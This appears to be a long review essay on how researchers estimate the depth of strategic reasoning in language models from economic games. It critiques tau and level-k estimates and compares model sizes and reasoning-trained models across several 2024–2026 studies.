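The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next token, also affects the precision estimate, so a low estimate may reflect the temperature more than the model's grasp of the game. In the researchers' bluffing game, a fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as the quantal response model did. The researchers now treat the fitted precision as a summary of behaviour in one setting and don't compare it with human estimates.

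Another problem is that the formula λ(k) = γk assumes a step-4 player is four times as precise as a step-1 player, so it can't describe a player who reasons deeply but chooses carelessly. And when γ is zero, players at every step choose at random, so tau has no effect on the fit. For GLM-4, Jia and colleagues report a γ of 0.000 in 12 of 13 games, with taus from 0.17 to 1.49, so those taus give no information about the model's depth.

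All three estimators also assume that the player cares only about its own payoff. A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma looks like a level-0 player even if it has thought carefully about the other player. Liu and colleagues found that estimated levels fell for most models after a short chat with another copy of the same model acting as an "advisor". For GPT-4o-mini, the Poisson estimate dropped from 0.61 to 0.05. They suggest that the chat made models more cooperative. If so, the drop reflects a change of goal, and the models may still be reasoning as deeply as before.

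### One model is not a population

Camerer and colleagues designed tau to describe a group of people who think to different depths. A hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one person. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 puts only 22 percent of players at step 3, so it fits badly if the model takes exactly three steps every time. A Poisson distribution also fits badly if answers cluster at both low and high steps. Kader and Lee note that a low tau then tends to fit best, despite the cluster of deep answers.

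Raising the temperature doesn't make one model's answers vary the way a population's do. Teo found that it widened the single peak in a model's answers without adding peaks at other levels. The relative spread was 0.109 for a single configuration, 0.179 for several configurations pooled, and 0.200 for people. Researchers who report a tau for a language model should also publish the raw counts, since very different sets of answers can produce the same tau.

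### How CHBench arrived at a maximum level of 4

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each pair of models played 15 two-player games for 30 rounds, and each model had to answer with only a number. To decide how many levels to allow, the researchers compared fits with maximums of 3, 4 and 5. Levels in their formulas start at 0 and stop one short of the maximum, so with a maximum of 4, the deepest player is at level 3.

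Going from level 3 to level 4 improved the likelihood by more than 2 percent for most models in the Poisson version, but didn't improve it for most models in the level-k version. Going from level 4 to level 5 added little in either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was almost zero between the predicted strategies at levels 3 and 4 for every model. Liu and colleagues concluded that level 4 was enough and that level 5 was already overfitting.

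The games would probably have led to this conclusion no matter how deeply the models could reason. Ten of the games have two actions per player and five have three. Level 0 picks at random, and each higher level has one best response (barring ties), so a two-action game can separate at most levels 0 to 2 and a three-action game at most levels 0 to 3. In every game, level 4 has to repeat the action of a lower level. The divergence compares predictions from the fitted formula, so it is a poor test of what the language models can do.

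The maximum level also changes the score. On the same answers, GPT-4o's mean level in the Poisson version is 0.64 with a maximum of 3, 1.25 with 4 and 1.90 with 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that means from different maximums aren't comparable. The baseline prompt contains no information about the opponent, so there was little reason for the estimates to change across opponents, though they cite this stability as a sign of robustness.

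A maximum depth of 4 is too low for models that can reach depth 9 or 10 when told how deeply the opponent reasons. In the 11–20 game, a player who takes seven steps asks for 13. An analysis that stops at level 3 or 4 has to treat that request as a mistake or a random pick. Kader and Lee classify every request of 15 or less as random, which works for people because they rarely reason that deeply. It is riskier for models, because one that worked through five best responses and asked for 15 every time would be classified as random.

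A better rule is to set the maximum at the greatest depth the game can distinguish, include a separate type for random choices, and check whether the estimate changes when the maximum is raised or lowered by one. Models may still take only two or three steps when nobody tells them what to expect, but the analysis should test this instead of assuming it.

### Reading depth from the written reasoning

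A researcher can also estimate depth from what the model writes before it answers. Zhang and Sarkar find the level of the action that the model predicts its opponent will take, then add one. In their modified 11–20 game, the actions at levels 0 to 3 are 70, 68, 66 and 64, so a model that predicts 66 and plays 64 has a depth of 3 by both its written prediction and its choice.

The text a model writes can clarify its reasoning when its action is ambiguous. It may show whether a model that answers 0 in the beauty contest reasoned down to 0 step by step or recited the equilibrium, or whether the Qwen model started from 100 to reach 44.44.

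Reading a model's reasoning can also show that its tau is misleading. Researchers working with Jia and colleagues classified samples of reasoning, some of them summaries, without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-o1 mostly used maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how deeply the opponent reasons. Yet it had the highest tau of the 16 models in the main comparison for the basic competitive game, at 4.74, because its choices in that game happened to look like those of a deep reasoner.

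In Zhang and Sarkar's tests, stated and played depth nearly matched when the prompt described the opponent's level, but diverged when models had to infer it from noisy histories. A match makes a lucky guess less likely, because the written reasoning includes a belief that fits the action. But Zhang and Sarkar claim only consistency, and a model could choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it. A match also doesn't show that the depth was right, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stated and played the same depth when both were one level too low. A more direct test of whether the reasoning drives the choice would be to change the expected action partway through the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether its answer changes to match.

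## Comparing models of different size

The cleanest way to test whether models with more parameters take more steps of strategic reasoning is to compare several sizes from one model family, because a developer usually trains them on similar data and in similar ways. A small model from one company and a large model from another differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show much about the effect of size.

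Two models of the same size from the same company can behave very differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran twelve open-weight models through classic economic experiments. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them. Both have about 7 billion parameters, so something else about the newer generation made the difference. A fair test of size therefore compares models with the same generation, instruction tuning, numerical compression and reasoning mode.

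### Six sizes of Qwen 2.5

Teo tested Qwen 2.5 at 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the public goods game, Teo combined these sizes with five sampling temperatures, two levels of compression, two kinds of training (with and without instruction tuning) and three prompt framings. Twenty-four groups of four agents played each of the 360 combinations.

The beauty contest gives a more direct measure of depth. At three of the five temperatures, guesses fell with each increase in model size from 0.5 to 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, as they would if larger models took more steps of reasoning. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042, which is the 1-in-24 chance that four sizes would fall in this order at random. But the test leaves out the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models, which did not fit the pattern, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. At the lowest and highest temperatures,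 guesses did not fall consistently even across the four remaining sizes (rank correlations of −0.8 and −0.4).

The 3-billion-parameter model's average guess was about 0.9 with four-bit compression, about 44.5 with eight-bit compression, and 39.16 at sixteen bits. The lowest average may not come from reasoning about best responses at all. Teo's prompt gives the multiplier as 0.6667, and a model damaged by compression could easily average about 0.9 if it often repeated that number.

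The 32-billion-parameter model always answers 44.44, which is two steps of reasoning from an anchor of 100 but only about a third of a step from an anchor of 50. Using 100 as the anchor for every model in the family doesn't restore the trend, because it adds the same number of steps to each. The largest model could continue the trend only if it started from 100 while the smaller ones started from 50.

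Teo also looked for a size effect in the public goods game by telling each model how much the other players gave on average and recording how much the model gave in return. The slope of this relationship shows how strongly a model matches others' contributions. Across the five temperatures, the slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion. Human conditional cooperators, people who give more when others do, have slopes of 0.5 to 0.7.

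The three models' slopes ranked in the same order at all five temperatures, but the estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model are very uncertain. At a temperature of 0.7, its slope exceeded that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.09, about half the standard error of the difference. The slopes of the smallest and largest models differed by 0.39, more than three standard errors.

Teo treats this slope as the public goods game's equivalent of reasoning depth. But a selfish player who works out the best reply gives nothing whatever the others do, so their slope is zero. A steeper slope therefore shows that larger models responded more to the number in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they reasoned through more steps.

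Among instruction-tuned models with a neutral prompt, final-round contributions did not change steadily with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 9.8, 13.0, 11.5, 15.6, 12.5 and 8.0 tokens out of 20. The largest model came closest to the selfish equilibrium of zero, and the smallest was next closest. Across all 360 combinations, average contributions over the last five rounds were about 0.6 tokens lower for each fourfold increase in size. Size had no detectable effect on first-round contributions, but instruction tuning raised them considerably.

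Size may also have affected whether models understood the prompt. Smaller models gave more when the prompt described the game as a competition, and larger models gave less. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it did, while smaller models gave about the same in both cases.

### When the same sizes give opposite trends

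Bin Tareaf and Teo both tested Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters in a public goods game with the same group size, number of rounds and payoffs. Final contributions rose with model size in Bin Tareaf's runs, from 48 to 79 percent of the endowment, but fell in Teo's, from 78 to 62 percent. Differences in the prompts and other settings were enough to reverse the apparent effect of doubling the model's size.

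Bin Tareaf also tested four sizes of the newer Qwen3 family on the 11–20 game, with thinking mode turned off. The measure was the distance between each model's requests and those of Arad and Rubinstein's students, where 0 is a perfect match. This distance fell from 0.637 at 4 billion parameters to 0.576 at 8 billion, 0.218 at 14 billion and 0.062 at 32 billion. Bin Tareaf concludes that strategic depth improves steadily with size in this family.

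The distances don't support that conclusion, because they measure similarity to humans rather than the number of reasoning steps. A model that always requested 12 would score 0.576, the same as the 8-billion model. To reach 0.637, the 4-billion model must have requested 11 most of the time. Counting down from 20, a request for 12 is eight steps deep and a request for 11 is nine, so the smallest model would be the deepest reasoner if these results were treated as levels. More likely, the small models requested low numbers without working through the best replies.

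The score of the 14-billion-parameter model is ambiguous too, because always asking for 19 (one step deep) gives a distance of 0.224 and always asking for 16 (four steps deep) gives 0.216. Distinguishing these strategies requires the counts of individual requests. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest made choices much closer to those of the students. In Qwen 2.5, however, the distance rose from 0.166 at 7 billion parameters to 0.224 at 14 billion.

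### Llama 3.1 at 8 and 405 billion parameters

Jia and colleagues made the best-known comparison of reasoning depth across models, testing 22 models on 13 small games with 30 trials per game. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers list six of them separately because they were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked for only a row or column number, without any thinking, so standard models had to choose without writing out their reasoning.

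Llama 3.1 8B has a higher tau than Llama 3.1 405B in 8 of the 13 games. Jia and colleagues cite results like this as evidence that size isn't the only factor in reasoning quality. That is probably true, but the Llama comparison is poor evidence for it. The table gives both tau and the fitted precision for those eight games, because tau is meaningless where precision is zero.

| Game | Tau, 8B | Tau, 405B | Precision, 8B | Precision, 405B |
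|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, baseline | 1.298 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 1.461 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.000 | 0.589 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 1.548 | 0.177 | 0.000 | 16.412 |
| Stag hunt, baseline | 1.066 | 0.379 | 1.009 | 0.000 |
| Stag hunt, high payoff | 0.717 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, baseline | 1.431 | 1.368 | 0.337 | 0.025 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, low punishment | 1.475 | 1.180 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
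| Signaling | 2.336 | 1.543 | 48.384 | 37.102 |

In six of the eight games, at least one of the models had a precision of zero, meaning that its choices were fit no better than by random play. In the competitive games, this was true of the supposedly deeper 8-billion-parameter model, while the 405-billion-parameter model responded to payoffs. In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, both models were close to random. The only remaining evidence comes from the signaling game, in which one player sees the true payoffs and the other sees false ones. One game with 30 trials and no confidence intervals isn't enough to show that the smaller model reasons more deeply.

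The five games in which the larger model has the higher tau are no more informative, since at least one precision is zero in four of them. The overall count also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, the 8-billion-parameter model led in only 5 of the 13 games, and it trailed by 0.01 or less in three of the others.

IBM's Granite 3.1 family is a better example of a smaller model scoring higher. The 3-billion-parameter version has a higher tau than the 8-billion-parameter version in 11 of the 13 games, and in most games the fit to its choices is much better than chance. But the smaller version is a mixture-of-experts model and the larger one is dense, so size isn't the only difference.

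### Large differences without a change in size

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same base model and number of parameters, but R1 received additional training in reasoning. R1 has a higher tau in 10 of the 13 games. In the stag hunt with high payoffs, where both players do best if they cooperate but cooperating alone is costly, tau is 0.003 for V3 and 4.226 for R1. In the baseline competitive game, it is 0.142 for V3 and 0.075 for R1. The largest gap in tau between the two Llama models, which differ fiftyfold in size, is only 1.4.

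The exact values may be unreliable because the rows for the two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, are probably swapped in either the main results or the appendix. In the main results, R1 has the same tau as GPT-o3-mini in six games, but in the appendix, V3's precision matches GPT-o3-mini's in seven games.

Models can also differ in the rule they use to choose a move. Jia and colleagues compared the reasoning of three leading models. GPT-o1 mostly applied maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. GPT-o3-mini tried to predict the other player's move and respond to it, but sometimes fell back on maximin. DeepSeek-R1 assumed the other player would pursue their own payoff, which worked well when the players' interests were aligned and less well when they were opposed.

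The researchers use these styles to explain why each model did well in some games and badly in others. That explanation fails for GPT-o1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model has a tau of 0.143. The worst-case rule picks defection, as does every level from 1 up, so a model following that rule should have a high tau. According to the appendix, the fitted model gave GPT-o1's choices a probability of about 98 percent. With a tau of 0.143, that probability could be at most 32 percent, so the reported tau, the 98 percent figure, or both must be wrong.

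### Longer reasoning and distilled models

Jia and colleagues also counted the tokens that these three models used in the baseline version of three games.

| Game | GPT-o1: tokens, tau | GPT-o3-mini: tokens, tau | DeepSeek-R1: tokens, tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7,747, 4.74 | 8,938, 1.31 | 10,980, 0.08 |
| Stag hunt | 3,198, 2.80 | 5,967, 3.55 | 1,765, 3.55 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3,473, 0.14 | 5,944, 3.35 | 2,318, 2.72 |

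In the competitive game, the model with the shortest reasoning chain had the highest tau. In the stag hunt, the models with the longest and shortest chains tied for the highest tau. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model with the longest chain had the highest tau. The researchers suggest that long chains often reflect hesitation. They found that DeepSeek-R1's chains in the competitive game repeatedly expressed doubt without leading to a better choice.

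Longer reasoning did not reliably go with better choices, but this doesn't show that extra thinking is useless. All three models wrote the most in the competitive game, which has nine possible outcomes instead of four, so length partly reflects the game's difficulty. The comparison is also between different models rather than different thinking budgets for the same model.

The six distilled models, which were trained on R1's output, provide another comparison of sizes. Four are Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their average tau across the 13 games rises with size, from 0.87 to 1.03, 1.40 and 1.65, but tau rises at every step in only one of the games.

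The last increase also depends on two suspicious values. In both games with uncertain payoffs, the 32-billion-parameter model has a tau of 4.225, the same probable ceiling that R1 and three other models hit, so matching R1 there isn't evidence that the distilled model reasons as deeply. Without these two games, the average peaks at 1.34 for the 14-billion-parameter model and falls to 1.19 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Jia and colleagues don't report how precise the distilled models' depth estimates are, so it is unclear which estimates are reliable.

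### Model families from 2026

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models against one another in five games, running each match-up 300 times. The models included three sizes of IBM's Granite 4.1 and two of Qwen3.5. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Game | Granite 3B | Granite 8B | Granite 30B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 35B |
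|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 87.5 | 69.6 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| Colonel Blotto | 50.6 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Cournot duopoly | 26.0 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 23.2 | 42.0 |
| Stag hunt | 74.3 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Vickrey auction | 74.3 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 71.4 |

The smallest Granite model earned the most, or about as much as the best of its family, in every game. The middle-sized model, Granite 8B, did worst in three. In Chicken, each player either swerves or dares, and the worst outcome is for both to dare. Granite 8B dared in 96 percent of games, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. Its worse results therefore reflect a difference in how willing the models were to take risks, and may have nothing to do with reasoning depth.

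The larger Qwen3.5 model earned more than the smaller one in four of the five games. The gain was greatest in the Cournot duopoly, where two firms each choose how much to produce and their combined output sets the price. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the larger model, with 35 billion parameters, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the smaller model uses.

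Across all ten models, the correlation between size and payoff was 0.37. It was 0.66 in the Cournot game and 0.12 in the stag hunt. Only the Cournot correlation is significant at the 5 percent level, which requires about 0.63 with ten models. Mammadli and colleagues suggest that the Cournot game demands more reasoning, which may be why size matters more there. However, the largest model is a Llama, and Llama models competed aggressively at both sizes. Even the 8-billion-parameter Llama had the third-highest payoff in that game, so model family probably explains some of the correlation.

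Other comparisons are mixed too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters in a game where players must coordinate without communicating. Size strongly affected scores in one player role but had little effect in the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 test of social intelligence on which Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did about equally well.

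### Steadily, in jumps or up to a point?

None of these studies shows depth rising steadily across every size in a family. The best evidence for an increase comes from Teo's beauty contest, where depth rose across four sizes up to 14 billion parameters. It is unclear whether depth stops rising beyond about that size, because the evidence for a stop comes from one model that always gave the same answer, and that answer has two plausible interpretations.

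Strategic behavior may also change abruptly with model size. In Teo's public goods game, only the 32-billion-parameter model responded to whether the game had a fixed end. In Bin Tareaf's 11–20 game, models' choices became much closer to human choices between 8 and 14 billion parameters. But with only a few sizes tested in each family, it is hard to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one between two tested sizes.

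Size probably helps very small models, some of which struggle to follow the game at all, but its effect on reasoning depth beyond about 14 billion parameters is unknown. Parameter count may not be the main limit at larger sizes, since models of about 30 billion parameters kept up with DeepSeek's top model in most of the games that Zhang and Sarkar used. This is only a hint, because those models came from different makers and could reason before answering.

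It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models of December 2026. Most of the families above have no model larger than 35 billion parameters, and the makers of the strongest models generally don't publish model sizes.

A better test would run Zhang and Sarkar's games on at least five dense models from one recent family, all with the same compression, with reasoning turned off and then on. It would also need enough runs of each game. Mammadli and colleagues needed 20 runs per match-up to rank two models reliably in the Cournot game, but 200 in Colonel Blotto. The 30 trials that Jia and colleagues used may therefore be enough for some games and far too few for others.

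## Comparing reasoning-trained models with standard models

The gap in tau between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning-trained version, R1, suggests that reasoning training may matter more than size. But most studies compare models that differ in much more than reasoning training, so it is hard to say what caused a gain.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can compare a base model with a reasoning-trained version of it, as with V3 and R1, to measure the combined effect of everything the training added. They can also switch a single trained model's thinking mode on and off, which isolates the effect of the reasoning it writes before each answer.

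These two designs can give different results, because a model may keep some of what it learned in reasoning training even when it answers immediately. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested models on the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a higher score than defecting, whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 60 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason before answering, cooperated 100 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from training, though the two generations also differ in data, size and safety tuning.

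*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the same weights with thinking on and off, changing only the provider's reasoning setting. Anthropic offers a cap on thinking tokens, OpenAI and Google offer effort levels, and Together AI, which hosts open models, offers an on/off switch. These settings don't produce comparable amounts of computation, so a larger gain for one maker's model may only mean that its "on" setting allows more thinking.

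The prompt can also reduce the difference between the thinking and non-thinking conditions. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) gave Qwen3 identical prompts with thinking on and off in variants of tic-tac-toe. The prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so the model could still have written out its reasoning with thinking off. To rule out written reasoning, a researcher needs to ask for the move alone and check how many tokens the model used.

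### Kader and Lee's three games

Kader and Lee's study, revised in October 2025, is the most detailed comparison of strategic depth in standard and reasoning-trained models. They tested three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning-trained ones (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The newest, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so all six are far behind the strongest models of December 2026. None of the standard models has the same base model as its reasoning-trained counterpart.

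Each model gave 100 independent answers per condition. The prompts asked the model to act as a human decision maker and described the other players as human. The baseline beauty contest had 11 players and a multiplier of two-thirds, and each other version changed one feature.

The second game was a two-person guessing game that Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed in 2006. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other player's guess. Suppose player 1 can guess from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and player 2 can guess from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. Level-0 players guess the middle of their ranges, 500 and 300. At level 1, player 1 guesses half of 300, which is 150, and player 2 wants to guess 750 but is limited to 500. Player 1 guesses 250, 112.5 and 187.5 at levels 2 to 4, and reaches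 the equilibrium guess of 100 at level 5.

This game is a good test of depth because the guesses can jump up and down, and the number of steps to equilibrium varies from 1 to 11 across the 16 versions. It also appears less often in published writing than the beauty contest, so the models' training data probably contains less of it.

The third game was the 11–20 money request game. Kader and Lee also ran a "costless" version, in which every request below 20 earns the same basic payment of 17. The table shows the estimated tau for each model.

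| Game | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 | Claude 4 Thinking | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, baseline | 2.39 | 4.42 | 2.87 | 4.00 | 0.86 | 2.46 | 0.00 |
| Multiplier of 1/2 | 0.56 | 2.52 | 1.50 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.12 | 1.08 |
| Multiplier of 4/3 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Two players | 0.87 | 7.09 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
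| Unspecified number of players | 0.83 | 3.43 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 0.77 | 2.22 | 3.01 |
| Median instead of average | 1.09 | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 0.00 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Two-person guessing game | n/a | 2.84 | 0.69 | 1.94 | n/a | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| 11–20, costless | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 1.89 | 2.45 |

In 21 of the table's 25 comparisons between a reasoning-trained model and the standard model from the same company, the reasoning-trained model has the higher tau. It has the same tau in three and a lower one in one. This pattern is hard to explain by chance, but some of the individual gaps are less impressive than they look.

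In the baseline game, o1-preview leads GPT-4 by about two steps on the tau scale (4.42 versus 2.39). But each step in the cognitive hierarchy model lowers the guess by less than a level-k step does. The two tau values imply average guesses of about 17.5 for o1-preview and 27 for GPT-4. Under level-k, those guesses correspond to about 2.6 and 1.5 steps, so the lead shrinks to about one step.

The largest number in the table, o1-preview's 7.09 with two players, is weak evidence of seven steps of reasoning. Kader and Lee point out that with two players and a multiplier below 1, the lower guess always wins. Choosing 0 is therefore safe whatever the other player does, and a model can choose it without considering the other player's reasoning.

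In the guessing game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only standard model left in the comparison, because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 failed the best-response check. Of the three reasoning-trained models, only o1-preview has a confidence interval (1.78 to 4.08) entirely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (0.00 to 1.43). All three have intervals that overlap with the human one. Excluding GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 probably understates the advantage of reasoning training, since a model that can't work out one best response is unlikely to work out several.

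### Where the advantage shrinks

With a multiplier of 4/3, each step of reasoning in the beauty contest raises the choice instead of lowering it. The choices are 50, 66.7, 88.9 and then 100, which is the equilibrium. Although reaching it takes only three steps, o1-preview falls to 0.95 and the other five models fall to 0.

All six models could work out a best response in this version when told the other players' numbers. Kader and Lee suggest that the models did badly because published examples of the game almost always count downward. If so, familiarity with those examples probably raised the baseline scores too. The raw guesses would help test this explanation. A language model that counted down from 50 out of habit would answer below 50, but the fitted statistical model could only treat that answer as step 0 with noise.

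In the 11–20 game, people did better than every model by this measure. Among the reasoning-trained models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Thinking took about one step of reasoning on average, and Claude 4 Thinking took none. Gemini's tau understates its performance because its answers formed more than one cluster. When the researchers instead estimated the share of answers at each level, Gemini did about as well as people or better.

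Claude 4 Thinking's score of 0 is also hard to interpret. Its requests tended to be lower than those of Arad and Rubinstein's students, so counting requests of 15 or less as random may have hidden some deep reasoning. The low requests could also reflect carelessness, since Gemini 1.5, a standard model which showed little sign of deep reasoning elsewhere, also made them.

In the costless version, Claude 4 Thinking's tau rises from 0 to 1.64, even though the sequence of best replies is still 19, 18, 17 and so on. Reasoning-trained models beat the standard model from the same company in all three pairs. Their small advantage in the original game may therefore come partly from how models weigh a guaranteed payment against a possible bonus.

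Standard models also improved when they could learn from earlier rounds. Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same model play the beauty contest for ten rounds, showing them the average and the target number after each round. All the models except Gemini 1.5 ended close to equilibrium, including when the multiplier was 4/3, and the reasoning-trained models generally got there faster. As with Nagel's students, the models could have done this by moving toward the last winning number, without reasoning any more deeply.

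### Was there a sharp transition?

Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning was "virtually absent" in standard models and appeared with reasoning-trained ones. The boundary looks less sharp in their own estimates. In the baseline beauty contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, has a higher tau than Gemini 2.0 Thinking. In the median version, it has a higher tau than both Gemini 2.0 Thinking and its own successor, Claude 4 Thinking.

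The study also can't separate the effect of reasoning training from other changes between model generations. The two Claude versions were released seven months apart, and GPT-4 and o1-preview about a year and a half apart. Kader and Lee think reasoning training is the most likely explanation, which is plausible, but better data or better general training could have produced some of the gains.

Kader and Lee also suspect that later standard models have learned from reasoning-trained ones. If so, the gap between the two types should narrow over time, even if reasoning training caused all of it. A small gap between two models from 2026 would then be poor evidence that reasoning training doesn't matter.

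### Suites of many games

Before reasoning-trained models became available, researchers tested models on collections of games such as GTBench and GAMA-Bench, both from 2024. GTBench has ten games, including Connect-4, Kuhn poker, Nim and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, models failed at games with no chance and no hidden information but were competitive in games involving chance. Pretraining on code helped a lot, but prompting a model to think step by step didn't always help. o1-preview did better than the other models tested on EgoSocialArena, another 2024 suite, but still scored at least 11 percent below people.

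*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on a much larger suite of 38 games, with 51,906 trials in total. Scores for coordination, competition and strategic depth were fairly similar across models, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

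The ratio is so large partly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) gives a fairer comparison. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation (calculated from the published rates).

The models also faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against scripted strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because after an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent.

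The similar depth scores are weaker evidence that the models reason equally deeply. The depth category combines two beauty contests, two centipede games and the 11–20 game. The beauty contests run for ten rounds with feedback, so a model's average guess reflects learning as well as its initial depth.

Affonso's 11–20 game differs from Arad and Rubinstein's. If the two requests add up to more than 20, which they always do because each player must request at least 11, only the lower one is paid. Ties are split. Affonso gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but a player who expects the other to request 15 does better by requesting 14. The same reasoning applies at each step down to 11, so a score based on distance from 15 would reward the wrong answer.

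Affonso also concludes that a model's maker explains more of the differences in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The paper supports this with averages for each maker but doesn't report how much of the variation each factor explains. The published cooperation rates imply that the maker accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between models. But randomly sorting the 25 models into seven groups of the same sizes as the makers' groups would account for 25 percent on average, so the evidence that the maker matters is fairly weak.

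The comparison by reasoning ability is even weaker. Affonso labels only three of the 25 models as thinking models and groups Gemini 3 Pro with the standard models, while de Melo and colleagues classify Gemini 3 as a reasoning model. If many of the standard models also reasoned before answering, the comparison would miss much of the effect of reasoning.

Cooperation also differed greatly between generations, falling from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rising from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who compared an older standard model with a newer reasoning-trained one could therefore conclude that reasoning greatly reduces cooperation or greatly increases it, depending on which company's models they compared.

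### The same model with thinking on and off

Affonso's data include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with thinking on and off, and the DeepSeek pair. Strategic depth scores were higher with thinking in all three comparisons, though the problems with the depth games also apply to these scores.

Turning on reasoning within the same model barely changed cooperation, which went from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Claude Haiku and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini Flash, both within the margin of error. From V3 to R1, cooperation rose from 31.0 to 36.6 percent. These changes are very small compared with the differences between models, which suggests that thinking before each move has little to do with why some models cooperate so much more than others. Whether reasoning makes models more likely to free-ride depends on the game.

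A much larger effect appears in *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative benchmark in which players with different information and limited communication must take the right actions on a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 setups in each thinking mode. Teams succeeded in 20.4 percent with thinking off and 59.7 percent with unlimited thinking, but capping thinking removed most of the gain. With unlimited thinking, this relatively small model outperformed all but two of the models in the main comparison.

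The closest equivalent for competitive games is a comparison of low and high reasoning effort, which probably understates the effect of switching thinking on. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) used a program to generate new two-player betting games that models couldn't have memorised. Four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) played identical deals against the same opponents at both settings. All four won more chips at high effort, but only 0.06 to 0.53 more per game, and only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was statistically significant. With 260 pairs of deals spread over four models, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

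No one appears to have run Kader and Lee's three games on a single 2026 model with thinking on and off. This inexpensive experiment would show how much of the advantage in their table comes from written reasoning.

### Which games gain most and least

In Kader and Lee's data, reasoning-trained models averaged 3.1 steps more than standard ones in the two-player beauty contest and 1.6 to 1.8 steps more in the other versions with a multiplier below 1. The difference was only 0.4 steps in the original 11–20 game and 0.3 in the beauty contest with a multiplier of 4/3. The advantage was therefore largest in versions where a familiar downward calculation, or a single insight about the rules, leads to the answer.

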